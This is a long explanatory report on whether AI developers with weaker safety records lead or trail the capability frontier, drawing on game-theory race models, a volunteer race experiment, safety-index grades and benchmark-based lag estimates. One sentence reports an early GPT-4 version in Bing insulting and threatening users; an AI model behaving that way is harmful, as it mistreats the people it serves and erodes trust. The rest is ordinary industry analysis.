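# Fast following and frontier pushing by less cautious AI developers

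## Two ways to compete, and which developers count as less cautious

Frontier pushing and fast following are two strategies by which companies compete in building general-purpose AI models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents. A company pushes the frontier when it reaches a level of capability before anyone else. It follows fast when it reaches a level soon after another company has shown it, usually at lower cost. The frontier here means the highest level of general capability that any publicly released model has reached at a given date, so unreleased models do not count. The developer at the frontier is the leader, and those behind it are followers. The lag is the time between a leader's release at some level and a follower's release at the same level.

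The distinction matters for AI safety because developers differ in how much they test their models, what safeguards they build and what they promise to do if a model proves dangerous. A common worry is that while a careful company spends time testing, its rivals can catch up or pull ahead. If so, the least careful companies might set the pace for everyone. But a company can compete without ever being first, and a careless company in second place poses a different problem from one in the lead.

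GPT-5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro illustrate the two strategies. OpenAI, the American maker of ChatGPT, released GPT-5 in August 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek released V4 Pro in April 2026. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested V4 Pro on nine sets of problems, from hacking challenges to olympiad mathematics, and found that it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old. (DeepSeek (2026) estimated that it was three to six months behind the frontier.) V4 Pro was also cheap to use. It cost less than GPT-5.4 mini, the closest American model in ability and price, on five of the seven tests where CAISI could compare them, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. These prices to users are weak evidence of what either company spent on development.

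A company is a follower here if it reaches a level of general ability after others do, but it can still invent new techniques. DeepSeek, for example, redesigned how V4 Pro handles very long documents. At a length of a million tokens (words or pieces of words), the model uses only 27% of the computation per token that its predecessor used.

Some companies follow on purpose. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told CNBC in April 2025 (via NBC San Diego) that Microsoft's strategy was "to really play a very tight second". He said that frontier models take a lot of capital, and that waiting three to six months for others to go first made it cheaper to build for particular uses. He still held this view a year later, when *Microsoft doesn’t mind following the leader on AI* (Albergotti, 2026) quoted him on the "enormous advantage in being just behind the frontier".

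### How developers train models and let people use them

Training a large language model starts with pretraining. The developer feeds the model an enormous quantity of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make it better at predicting each next token. DeepSeek pretrained V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, on 33 trillion tokens. A pretrained model has a lot of knowledge and skill but does not yet reliably follow instructions or work through a long task.

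Further training, which developers call post-training, supplies that. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples of good answers. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a checker or a second model scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. DeepSeek used both methods to train separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then trained a single model to reproduce what the specialists do. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), gains in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after initial training. A follower that already has a decent pretrained model can therefore narrow the gap with the leaders without repeating the most expensive step.

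Developers offer their models to the public in two main ways. Under API (application programming interface) access, the model stays on the developer's computers, and customers send text, receive text back and pay by the token. DeepSeek charged $1.74 per million tokens sent to V4 Pro and $3.48 per million received. The developer can watch for misuse, add filters or cut a customer off. With an open-weight model, the developer publishes the parameters, or weights, and anyone with enough hardware can run and modify the model. CAISI ran V4 Pro this way, on rented processors. Once the weights are published, the developer can't supervise their use or take them back. DeepSeek offers V4 Pro both ways, whereas OpenAI did not publish the weights of GPT-5.

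### Why skimping on safety might buy speed

The best-known formal model of the worry is *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), in which several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum μ, then chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

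A team that wins safely gets a payoff of 1, and a disaster gives everyone 0. If another team wins safely, the losers get 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. A team does not mind who wins when *e* = 0, but when *e* = 1 a rival's safe win is as bad for it as a disaster.

In this setup, each unit of safety a team gives up adds one unit of speed. A less careful team beats a more careful one whenever the difference in their precautions is larger than the difference in their capabilities. But precautions only range from 0 to 1, so a team that is behind by more than 1 in capability cannot win even if it takes no precautions. Skill therefore matters more than risk-taking when μ is large, and less when μ is small.

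Armstrong and colleagues then solved for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices where no team would gain by changing only its own choice. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

If no team knows any team's capability, including its own, all *n* teams choose the same safety level, μ/(*en*), or full safety if that figure exceeds 1. If each team knows only its own capability *x*, it chooses *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1), again capped at 1. In this case the weakest teams take the fewest precautions and still lose. If all capabilities are public, the top team sets its safety at Δ/*e*, where Δ is its lead over the runner-up. With maximum enmity and a lead of 0.3, the top team chooses a safety level of 0.3, which lowers its score to exactly the runner-up's capability. The runner-up could tie only by dropping every precaution, and winning that way would mean certain disaster, so it does not try.

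For two teams with *e* = 1 and μ = 2, these formulas give a disaster probability of zero when no team knows any team's capability, about 33% when each team knows only its own, and about 42% when all capabilities are public. In the public case, the probability rises to about 67% with five teams and falls to about 23% with two teams and half the enmity. Armstrong and colleagues concluded that enmity raises the danger and that more teams usually do too. They were surprised to find that more information also usually raises it.

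In all three cases of the model, the most capable team wins, so the least careful team wins only if it is also the most capable. Where teams know only their own capability, the winner is at least as careful as any loser. Racing raises the risk of disaster by making the eventual winner less careful than it would otherwise be. In the public case the follower never wins, but the leader is less careful when the follower is closer. With *e* = 1, halving the lead from 0.6 to 0.3 raises the chance of disaster from 40% to 70%.

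It is unclear how much of this applies to the industry today. Armstrong and colleagues assumed a race with one finish line and one prize, which excludes Suleyman's strategy of profiting from second place. They also assumed that safety work only slows a team down, which overstates the competitive disadvantage if some of it makes a model more useful to customers. In their model, each team also chooses only once, without seeing what its rivals do next.

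Later theorists have relaxed the last of these assumptions. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) let two firms adjust their speed at every moment while safety knowledge improves at a fixed rate. When the more capable firm gets ahead of that knowledge, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. If the risk is low, racing is the only equilibrium. If it is high, racing is not an equilibrium, because each firm would rather hold back than lose everything. At intermediate levels, either outcome can be an equilibrium. The risk in their model depends only on the more capable firm, so a follower adds no danger of its own until it catches up. That is a strong assumption when the follower has weaker safeguards. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) still treats competitive underinvestment in safety as a familiar mechanism, and cites a result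 by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues that splitting an industry among more firms shifts its resources towards speed.

There is much less evidence on how people behave in such a race. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired volunteers and had them choose repeatedly between Safe development, which moved them one step along a track, and Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each Unsafe choice added to the chance that a player who won or tied would suffer a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The results supported neither the experimenters' prediction that players facing a 90% maximum would play safer than those facing 60%, nor their prediction that players' general appetite for risk would predict their choices.

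In an analysis that the experimenters had not planned, the state of the race did predict Unsafe play. Across 338 participants, players chose Unsafe more often after their opponent had done so, and tended to choose it more when they were behind than when they were ahead. The evidence on the opponent's behaviour is fairly solid. The effect of position is less certain, because it was statistically significant only when the analysis accounted for players' first-round choices (p = 0.048, compared with p = 0.113 otherwise).

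Winners in the experiment also tended to have played Unsafe more often than losers, which seems the opposite of what Armstrong and colleagues derived. Differences in capability reconcile the two results. The volunteers all started level and had the same choice of speeds, so playing Unsafe was the only way to get ahead, and the rules nearly guaranteed that it would work. AI developers start with different amounts of computing power, staff, data and money, and those differences may be much larger than any advantage a company gains by testing less.

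### What "the less cautious win" could mean

People who say that careless developers win the race may have any of three claims in mind, and different evidence bears on each.

One possibility is that less cautious developers lead, meaning they reach new levels of capability first. Release dates and test scores can settle whether they do. A single clear case would show that it can happen, but it would take several to show that the cause was carelessness rather than money or talent.

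Another possibility is that less cautious developers trail careful companies by only months, so whatever a leader decides to withhold or protect soon becomes available from someone else. The relevant evidence is how long the lag is and whether it is growing or shrinking. Whether a lag counts as short depends on the purpose. An eight-month lead may be comfortable commercially but too short to prepare hospitals or power grids for a new kind of cyberattack.

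The remaining claim is that less cautious developers trail the leaders but change what the leaders do. On this view, leaders who see a rival close behind release models sooner, test them for less time or loosen their own rules. The public-information case in *Racing to the Precipice* suggests this would happen, but the claim is the hardest to test because it concerns motives. A company that shortens its testing may blame a careless rival for something it wanted to do anyway. It may also be reacting to another leader, since OpenAI, Anthropic and Google compete with one another and would still face that pressure if every less cautious developer closed.

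At any given time a developer either leads or trails, so the claim that less cautious developers lead conflicts with the claims that they trail closely and that they put pressure on the leaders. Those last two can both be true of the same developer.

### Grading caution

Testing these claims requires a way to tell which developers are less cautious. Less cautious developers are those whose published safety testing, safeguards and commitments are weaker than their rivals'. The term doesn't refer to their motives. The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology. The institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to June 3, 2026 and gave it to seven outside experts in AI and its governance.

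The experts graded each company in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks (a company's published rules for handling dangerous capabilities), existential safety (its plans for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds people), governance and accountability, and information sharing. They used American letter grades, with A+ worth 4.3 points, C worth 2 and F worth 0. Not every expert graded every domain, and each could weigh the 37 underlying indicators as they saw fit. The institute averaged the experts' grades within each domain and then averaged the domain scores. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) used much the same method a year earlier, with seven companies, six experts and 33 indicators.

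| Company | Based in | Summer 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | US | C+ (2.64) | C+ (2.66) |
| OpenAI | US | C (2.10) | C (2.28) |
| Google DeepMind | UK and US | C− (1.76) | C (2.01) |
| Meta | US | D (1.06) | D+ (1.32) |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI in 2025) | China | F (0.62) | D− (0.88) |
| Alibaba Cloud | China | not graded | D− (0.87) |
| xAI | US | D (1.23) | F (0.65) |
| DeepSeek | China | F (0.37) | F (0.47) |
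| Mistral | France | not graded | F (0.33) |

The widest gap between adjacent developers in the 2026 column is between Google DeepMind and Meta, so it is reasonable to count Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as more cautious and the other six as less cautious. The dividing line was less obvious in 2025, when Anthropic stood as far above OpenAI as Google DeepMind did above xAI. But the 2025 edition also supports this grouping, because only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, out of the seven companies it covered, reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale harm, such as help with biological or cyber terrorism.

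Of the six less cautious developers, two are American, three are Chinese and one is French. The three failing grades of 2026 went to one company from each region, and Mistral, which operates under the European Union's AI law, received the lowest score. Much of the debate about followers wrongly treats "less cautious" as meaning "Chinese".

The order within the group means little. xAI, which makes the Grok models and is now also called SpaceXAI (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #77*), scored below Z.ai and Alibaba overall in 2026 but above both in risk assessment, the domain closest to testing before release. Its overall score also roughly halved in the first year it did not return the institute's questionnaire, so some of the drop may reflect missing answers.

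The main weakness of the index is that the experts work mostly from what companies publish, plus the questionnaire, which five of the nine companies answered in 2026. The institute concedes that it cannot verify companies' claims and that it is hard to tell poor transparency from poor practice. A company that tests carefully but publishes nothing will score badly. The institute also noted in 2025 that the norms behind the grades, such as publishing one's own safety rules, are less common in Chinese business. China already regulates AI in ways that leave less to companies' own policies.

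The domain grades give a rough idea of how much this matters. The current harms domain relies most on measured behaviour, including how models perform on safety tests designed by outsiders. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C− in that domain in 2026, while Meta got a D−, so Meta's higher overall position depends heavily on documents and governance. Disclosure cannot fully explain the overall grades, though, because xAI and Mistral failed on current harms and DeepSeek got a D−.

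Mistral disputes the approach itself. In Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, the company argued that the index penalizes open models, whose users can add the safety controls that suit them, and that it is also risky to let a few firms decide in private what is safe. This argument has some force for a bank running a model on its own servers, but less for a user who wants the controls gone. Axios also observed that the institute has long pressed for aggressive action on catastrophic risk and that several of its graders share that concern. This probably makes all the grades harsher, but it is less clear that it would change the ranking.

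The more cautious developers are not necessarily cautious enough. Whether or not the grading is harsh, even the top grades are low. Anthropic got a C+, and no company got more than a D+ for existential safety in the 2026 grade table. The index also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened earlier pledges to pause.

The index doesn't grade some companies that matter to the race. These include Moonshot, the Chinese maker of the Kimi models, which DeepSeek counts among its leading open-weight competitors, and Microsoft, which is the most open about following as a strategy. Judging how careful those two are requires other evidence.

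## Whether a less cautious developer has led the frontier since 2023

None of the less cautious developers has clearly held first place since 2023 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the broadest long-running measure of the frontier. The closest any came was in July 2025, when xAI's Grok 4 was about level with OpenAI's best model for four weeks. Less cautious developers have come first on narrower rankings several times, and one can reasonably argue from the months around ChatGPT's release that carelessness can benefit a developer.

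The research group Epoch AI builds the index from many benchmarks, or standard tests, using item response theory. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 explains the method in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Each model has a single capability *C*. Each benchmark has a difficulty *D*, the capability needed to score 50%, and a slope *a*, which is larger when the benchmark separates similar models more sharply. The expected score is 1/(1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*))). Epoch estimates all these values together, so a good result on a hard benchmark counts for more than the same result on an easy one, and models can be compared even if they were tested on different benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

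The table lists every model that set a new high on the index, using scores that Epoch AI calculated on 1 September 2026. The last row comes from Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*. Each grade is the one the Future of Life Institute gave the developer in its summer 2025 or summer 2026 edition, whichever was closer to the model's release.

| In first place from | Model | Developer | ECI | Days in first place | Safety grade |
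|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 Mar 2023 | GPT-4 | OpenAI | 126.2 | 352 | C |
| 29 Feb 2024 | Claude 3 Opus | Anthropic | 126.5 | 40 | C+ |
| 9 Apr 2024 | GPT-4 Turbo | OpenAI | 127.6 | 34 | C |
| 13 May 2024 | GPT-4o | OpenAI | 128.8 | 38 | C |
| 20 Jun 2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Anthropic | 130.0 | 84 | C+ |
| 12 Sep 2024 | o1-mini | OpenAI | 136.6 | 96 | C |
| 17 Dec 2024 | o1 | OpenAI | 142.7 | 104 | C |
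| 31 Mar 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google DeepMind | 144.6 | 16 | C− |
| 16 Apr 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.1 | 55 | C |
| 10 Jun 2025 | o3-pro | OpenAI | 147.5 | 58 | C |
| 7 Aug 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 | 61 | C |
| 7 Oct 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | OpenAI | 150.3 | 42 | C |
| 18 Nov 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google DeepMind | 153.1 | 23 | C− |
| 11 Dec 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 155.1 | 56 | C |
| 5 Feb 2026 | GPT-5.3 Codex | OpenAI | 156.2 | 28 | C |
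| 5 Mar 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 158.6 | 49 | C |
| 23 Apr 2026 | GPT-5.5 Pro | OpenAI | 161.7 | 47 | C |
| 9 Jun 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | Anthropic | 162.5 | at least 84 | C+ |
| by 23 Oct 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, tied | Anthropic; OpenAI | above 166 | – | C+; C |

Of the 18 models from GPT-4 to Fable 5, OpenAI made 13, Anthropic three and Google DeepMind two. The grades for 2023 and 2024 are backdated, so they are weak evidence of how careful anyone was at the time. The exact order of the models is also uncertain, since Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points when the 90% interval around each score was more than six points wide. But which of the three companies led on a given day matters little here, because all three are in the more cautious group.

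Individual models now lead for shorter periods. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year and that the next longest lead, o1's, lasted a little over three months. Companies stay in first place longer than individual models do, because they often replace their own leading model with a newer one. OpenAI led continuously from mid-April to mid-November 2025, with four different models.

Epoch AI also reported that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 was American. The data behind that finding end in December 2025, but it still holds with scores from 2026 included. It doesn't show whether a less cautious developer has led, because xAI and Meta are also American. Meta came close to the frontier in July 2024, when its open-weight Llama 3.1 405B scored 129.0, a point behind Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

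### The candidates for an exception

xAI announced Grok 3 on 17 February 2025, and it went straight to the top of Arena, a website where visitors put a question to two unnamed models and vote for the better answer. It held or shared first place there until Gemini 2.5 Pro passed it in late March. Epoch's score is much less flattering. The version that Epoch tested, which came out in April, got 139.1. That is below three models that were already out in February: o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1. The comparison is a little unfair to xAI, since Grok 3 also had a reasoning mode that the tested version lacked. Even so, there is no broad measure on which Grok 3 clearly led.

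Grok 4, which xAI released on 9 July 2025, has a better claim to having led the frontier. The benchmarking company Artificial Analysis ranked it first at release. Epoch's scores have changed as more test results came in. In the data that ended in December 2025, Grok 4 scored 147.4 and OpenAI's o3 scored 146.8. In a later version, they were tied at 147.1. By September 2026, Grok 4 was at 146.9, just behind o3 and 0.6 points behind o3-pro. The uncertainty intervals around these scores are about three points wide or more, so the fairest description is a tie, which lasted 29 days until GPT-5 came out.

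Grok 4 was a real but brief exception to the rule that the careful companies lead. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D for safety that summer, but Grok 4 is poor evidence that skipping safety work helped. Epoch estimates that xAI trained it with about 5 × 10^26 computing operations, more than seven times its estimate for GPT-5. Both estimates are speculative, but if they are even roughly right, xAI caught up by using an enormous amount of computing power, which a careful company could also have done. If skipping safety work had also been a large advantage, Grok 4 should have been well ahead.

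DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model released on 20 January 2025, caused more alarm than either Grok. On Arena it ranked third overall, and tied with o1 for first after Arena adjusted for the length and formatting of answers. Grok 3 passed both models within a month. On Epoch's index R1 scored 139.7 against o1's 142.7, and the 90% intervals do not quite overlap. R1 beat every other model then available, including o1-preview, which was four months old. So R1 was a strong second, and the alarm came largely from who had made it and how cheaply.

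Kimi K3 is the most recent serious candidate. The Chinese developer Moonshot released it on 16 July 2026, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* reported that it had beaten Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol in Arena's tests of front-end coding (building the parts of a website that users see). In Arena's broader text ranking, it finished ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June. Moonshot has no safety grade. Its launch announcement gave results on 35 benchmarks, and scaling01 noticed that none of them covered cyber, biological or chemical risks. That is some reason to count Moonshot as less cautious, though a launch announcement is not a full account of a company's testing.

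Moonshot AI acknowledged in its *Kimi K3* announcement that the model's overall performance still trailed Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. By scaling01's count, K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of Moonshot's own 35 benchmarks, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Fable 5 on 12. Epoch later scored K3 at 157.3, five points below Fable 5, with six other models between them. Eight days after K3's release, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, which scored 161.6.

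Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came closer to the frontier. It was released on 23 October 2026, and Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* page ranked it fourth on the company's Intelligence Index, with a score of 55. Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* that it trailed Claude Opus 5.5, which scored 58, but beat three models tied on 53: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 4 Argon. He wrote that no open-weight model, or model about to become open-weight, had scored so high relative to the frontier before.

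Four days later, Artificial Analysis (2026) launched a new version of its index that gives 60% of the weight to tests whose questions or answers are private. Opus 5.5 stayed at 58 and GPT-6 Astra rose to 57, but K3.1 Pro dropped to 46. Anthropic and OpenAI models held the top five places, followed by Gemini 4 Argon at 50. The gap between the best open-weight model and the leader grew from 3 points to 12.

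One explanation is that Moonshot had tuned its model to public tests, or that the answers were in its training data. Another is that K3.1 Pro is weaker at the harder coding and science tasks added in the new version. Artificial Analysis changed the tasks and their secrecy at the same time, so the two explanations are hard to separate. Either way, K3.1 Pro did not lead, since it was three points behind Opus 5.5 even on the older index, which suited it best.

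### Why rankings disagree about China

Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, an annual survey of the field, reported that US and Chinese models had traded first place since early 2025. Its comparison uses Arena's ratings, which record what voters prefer. Epoch measures something different, so the two findings don't necessarily conflict.

On Arena's scale, the difference between two ratings predicts how often voters will choose one model over the other. A model with a 10-point lead should win about 51.4% of the time, so first place can change hands over differences that nobody would notice in use. People also tend to ask questions that several good models can answer. If two answers are both correct, people vote on style and clarity, and the result doesn't reflect the stronger model's extra ability. Epoch's index includes research-level mathematics and other tests that many models fail, and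 the leaders are further ahead on those. K3, for example, was first in Arena's front-end coding tests, but early results on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, put it behind GPT-5.2 Pro, which was seven months older.

The Intelligence Index falls between the two. scaling01 calculated that agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58% of the index's weight in July 2026, and suggested treating it as a measure of everyday usefulness. K3 ranked third on the index, less than two months behind the American frontier, but was about five months behind on a preliminary estimate of its ECI.

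The best of these measures depends on the question. A company choosing a chatbot for customer service has good reason to care about Arena. A measure dominated by the hardest tasks is more informative about who first reaches a dangerous capability, and Epoch's index is better for that. But it still averages over fields in which the ranking differs. Lee split the index by subject in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* and found Astra ahead of Fable 5.1 overall, by 166 to 164, but behind it in software engineering, by 164 to 167. A less cautious developer could in principle be first in one dangerous field while trailing on the average. K3's win in web design is not worrying, but it shows that a follower can specialise.

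### ChatGPT and the case for the opposing view

Epoch's record begins with GPT-4, so it leaves out the episode that best supports the view that less cautious companies win. In 2021 Google demonstrated LaMDA, a language model built for conversation. Some of the engineers who worked on it wanted to release it to the public, but Google declined, citing its standards for safety and fairness. Two of those engineers, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, left to found the chatbot company Character.AI. Anthropic trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and later said it had chosen to use the model for safety research rather than release it.

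OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and within about two months it had an estimated 100 million users. Google's management treated this as an emergency. Google announced a chatbot, Bard, on 6 February 2023, with a demonstration that contained a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope. Alphabet, Google's parent company, lost about $100 billion in market value in a day. Google opened Bard to the public in March anyway, and Bloomberg later reported that employees who had tried it urged the company not to release it. Anthropic also released Claude in March.

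OpenAI released a chatbot in November 2022, while two other companies held theirs back. OpenAI got the users, the fame and much of the investment that followed, and the other two then released their chatbots. OpenAI now has the second-best safety grade in the industry, but in 2022 it was less cautious than the other two about releasing a chatbot.

The launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 gave OpenAI a lead in release but not in capability. ChatGPT ran on a model from the GPT-3.5 series, which was not the best model OpenAI had. In March 2023, Anthropic said it had begun deploying Claude because the gap between Claude and the public state of the art had become smaller, which implies that Claude had been ahead. If so, a more cautious company probably led in capability during 2022, and nobody outside could tell.

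OpenAI took the lead in capability with GPT-4, which it handled quite differently. It finished training the model in August 2022, then spent more than six months testing it and adjusting its behaviour, with help from over 50 outside experts, before releasing it in March 2023. The testing did not prevent every problem. In February 2023 Microsoft put an early version of GPT-4 into its Bing search engine, where it insulted and threatened some users. But OpenAI still held back the world's best model for half a year and then led for another year, so it is a bad example of a developer winning by rushing.

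Google could have matched ChatGPT earlier by releasing LaMDA, but it seems to have had nothing to match GPT-4 in 2023. Caution about releasing its models therefore doesn't explain why it trailed that year. Epoch AI scores Gemini 1.0 Pro, the best Google model in general use at the end of 2023, at 116.9 and GPT-4 at 126.2, and their 90% intervals don't overlap.

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic gave selected partners access to Claude Mythos Preview, which it did not release to the public. scaling01 estimated the model's ECI at 161, when the best public model, GPT-5.4 Pro, was at 158.6. If limited releases counted, Mythos Preview would have taken first place two months before Fable 5 did. A record of public releases therefore tends to understate how far ahead cautious developers are, because they are more likely to hold a model back.

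The opposing view is still right that a lead in release brings in customers, usage data, and money for the next model. The ChatGPT episode also shows that one company's decision can change what two others do within four months. It is less clear that carelessness set off the episode. The New York Times reported in February 2023 that OpenAI had hurried ChatGPT out partly because it feared that rivals would release their own chatbots first. By that account, OpenAI was reacting to the same companies that were holding back, without knowing that they would keep doing so.

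### Which way causation runs

The leading companies have better safety grades than those behind them, but this does not show that caution helps a developer lead. Money could explain both the lead and the grades, because a company with billions in revenue can pay for computing power and a safety team, and its business customers and regulators will ask what the safety team has found. Leading could also make it easier to be cautious, or trailing could make companies careless.

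The race experiment by Fernández Domingos and Han bears on this last possibility. They recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 finished, and paired them as rival technology companies. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. In each round, players chose Safe or Unsafe. Against a Safe opponent, playing Safe earned 1 unit and playing Unsafe earned 2.4. Against an Unsafe opponent, playing Safe earned 0.6 and playing Unsafe earned 2. The prize for finishing ahead was 100 units, but the winner could suffer a setback that wiped out everything they had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the maximum for the winner's group (10%, 60% or 90%) multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe.

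The opponent's last move had the larger effect. In the fullest statistical model, for a player in an average position who had just played Safe, an Unsafe move by the opponent multiplied the player's odds of playing Unsafe next by about 1.8. That would raise a 50% probability to about 65%.

The effect of falling behind is smaller and depends on what both players chose in the previous round. If both had just chosen Safe, being one step further behind multiplied the odds of an Unsafe choice by about 1.34, which would raise a 50% chance to 57%. But if a player had just chosen Unsafe against a Safe opponent, players who were further ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. In a simpler model without these distinctions, being behind had no statistically significant effect, and the estimate pointed towards more Unsafe play by those in front. This is partly built into the game, since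 players who like to play Unsafe get ahead by doing so. The paper's title, which says that falling behind drives unsafe development, is therefore too strong, and the results fit better with players copying their rivals.

It is doubtful how much of this carries over to companies. The volunteers were individuals playing for small sums, 44% of them from South Africa, and they made about ten quick decisions each. Companies have boards, lawyers, regulators and reputations. A setback in the game hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the accidents that matter most in AI would hurt other people, which could make companies either more or less careful than the volunteers. The volunteers could also see exactly what their opponent had done. AI companies mostly can't see how thoroughly a rival has tested a model, so they may react to release dates instead. The direction of the main effect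 probably does carry over, because companies can copy a rival's risky move even when the stakes are large and the situation is complex.

Changes in companies' safety grades and positions between summer 2025 and June 2026 allow a crude check on the idea that companies become less cautious as they fall behind. xAI and Meta fit the idea. xAI's best model went from 0.6 points behind the leader on Epoch's index to almost 10, and the company's safety score fell, though the missing questionnaire may account for some of the drop. Meta went from about 14 points behind to 9, and its score rose. DeepSeek doesn't fit, because it slipped from about 6 points behind to 12 and its score rose slightly. Three companies over one year can't establish much, and DeepSeek's score had little room to fall.

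## How far the followers trail

At the end of July 2026, the best models from most of the less cautious developers were about four to eight months behind the frontier on the ECI. Other estimates from that year range from under two months to ten. The researchers mostly agree about how the models perform, but they chose different tests and converted scores into months in different ways.

### What a gap in scores means

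CAISI scores models with a simpler version of the item response theory behind the ECI. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The odds of success, p/(1 − p), equal e^(θ − δ). If two models try the same task, its difficulty δ cancels, so the ratio of their odds depends only on the difference between their abilities θ. CAISI rescales the abilities so that a 400-point lead means ten times the odds.

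On that scale, GPT-5.5 scored 1260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has about 14 times the odds of solving a given task (10^(460/400) ≈ 14). If V4 Pro solves a task half the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 93% of the time. If V4 Pro solves it 10% of the time, GPT-5.5 should solve it 61% of the time. But if V4 Pro solves it 99% of the time, GPT-5.5 can improve on that by at most one percentage point.

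Average scores on a test differ by less than this, because most tests include tasks that both models always solve or always fail. Suppose both models always solve a third of the tasks and always fail another third, and V4 Pro solves half of the rest. A fourteenfold advantage would then raise the total score only from 50% to 64%.

Arena's ratings use the same 400-point scale, but they measure the odds that a voter prefers one model's answer to another's. A 39-point lead means odds of 10^(39/400), or 1.25 to 1, so voters prefer the leader about 56% of the time. The same pair of models could be 39 points apart on Arena and 460 points apart on CAISI's scale. For example, the leader might give the only good answer on 12% of questions and win every vote on them, while both models answer the other 88% well and split those votes evenly. The leader would then win 56% of all votes, however badly its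 rival did on that 12%.

Kimi K3 was ahead in a comparison based on votes but far behind on a math benchmark. The Decoder reported that K3 had 1,679 points in Arena's front-end coding ranking against 1,631 for Claude Fable 5, which implies that voters prefer K3 about 57% of the time. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, K3 scored about 39%, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models scored close to 90%.

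The ECI formula has one more parameter than CAISI's, the slope *a* of each benchmark. A gap of *g* points multiplies the odds by e^(*ag*), so the same gap makes a bigger difference on a benchmark with a steeper slope. CAISI's formula is the special case in which every slope is the same. CAISI counted each of its five subject areas equally when it tested V4 Pro, whereas the ECI gives more weight to benchmarks that separate models well.

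An ECI gap therefore can't be converted into a single set of odds. Epoch AI offers a rough guide based on a measure from the research group METR, which times people on tasks and then finds the task length at which a model succeeds half the time. When the index launched, a five-point increase went with a doubling of that length. If that still holds, K3, which is about five points behind Fable 5 (157.3 against 162.5), can handle tasks about half as long.

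### Turning points into months

To convert a score gap into a time lag, one finds the date when the frontier was at the follower's present level. An exact match is rare because the frontier moves in jumps. When Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026, it scored higher than GPT-5.3 Codex, which was 5.3 months old, and lower than GPT-5.4 Pro, which was 4.4 months old, so its lag was between 4.4 and 5.3 months. scaling01 gave the same range from preliminary scores, and the range still holds after Epoch refitted the index and raised K3 and Fable 5 by about two points each.

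Another way to measure the lag is to draw a smooth trend line through each country's best models and measure the distance between the lines. Using this method, scaling01 estimated the Chinese lag at 6.1 months. A trend line is less sensitive to one unusually strong or weak release, but it can hide a real break in the trend.

Converting a gap in points into months also depends on how fast the leaders are moving. Epoch AI found that the frontier has advanced 14 points a year since the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. A five-point gap equals about four months at the faster rate and ten months at the slower one. At 25 points a year, scaling01's estimate for Anthropic alone, it equals less than two and a half months.

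Whether the gap is measured in points or months has made a large difference. In May 2024, DeepSeek-V2 was only three points behind the best American model, but its closest match was GPT-4, which was 14 months old, because the frontier had hardly moved in the year after GPT-4's release. Two years later, K3 was further behind in points but much less far behind in months. A follower can therefore appear to catch up in months just because the leaders have sped up. Months are better for estimating how long governments and companies have to prepare for a capability, and points are better for measuring how much stronger the leader's model is.

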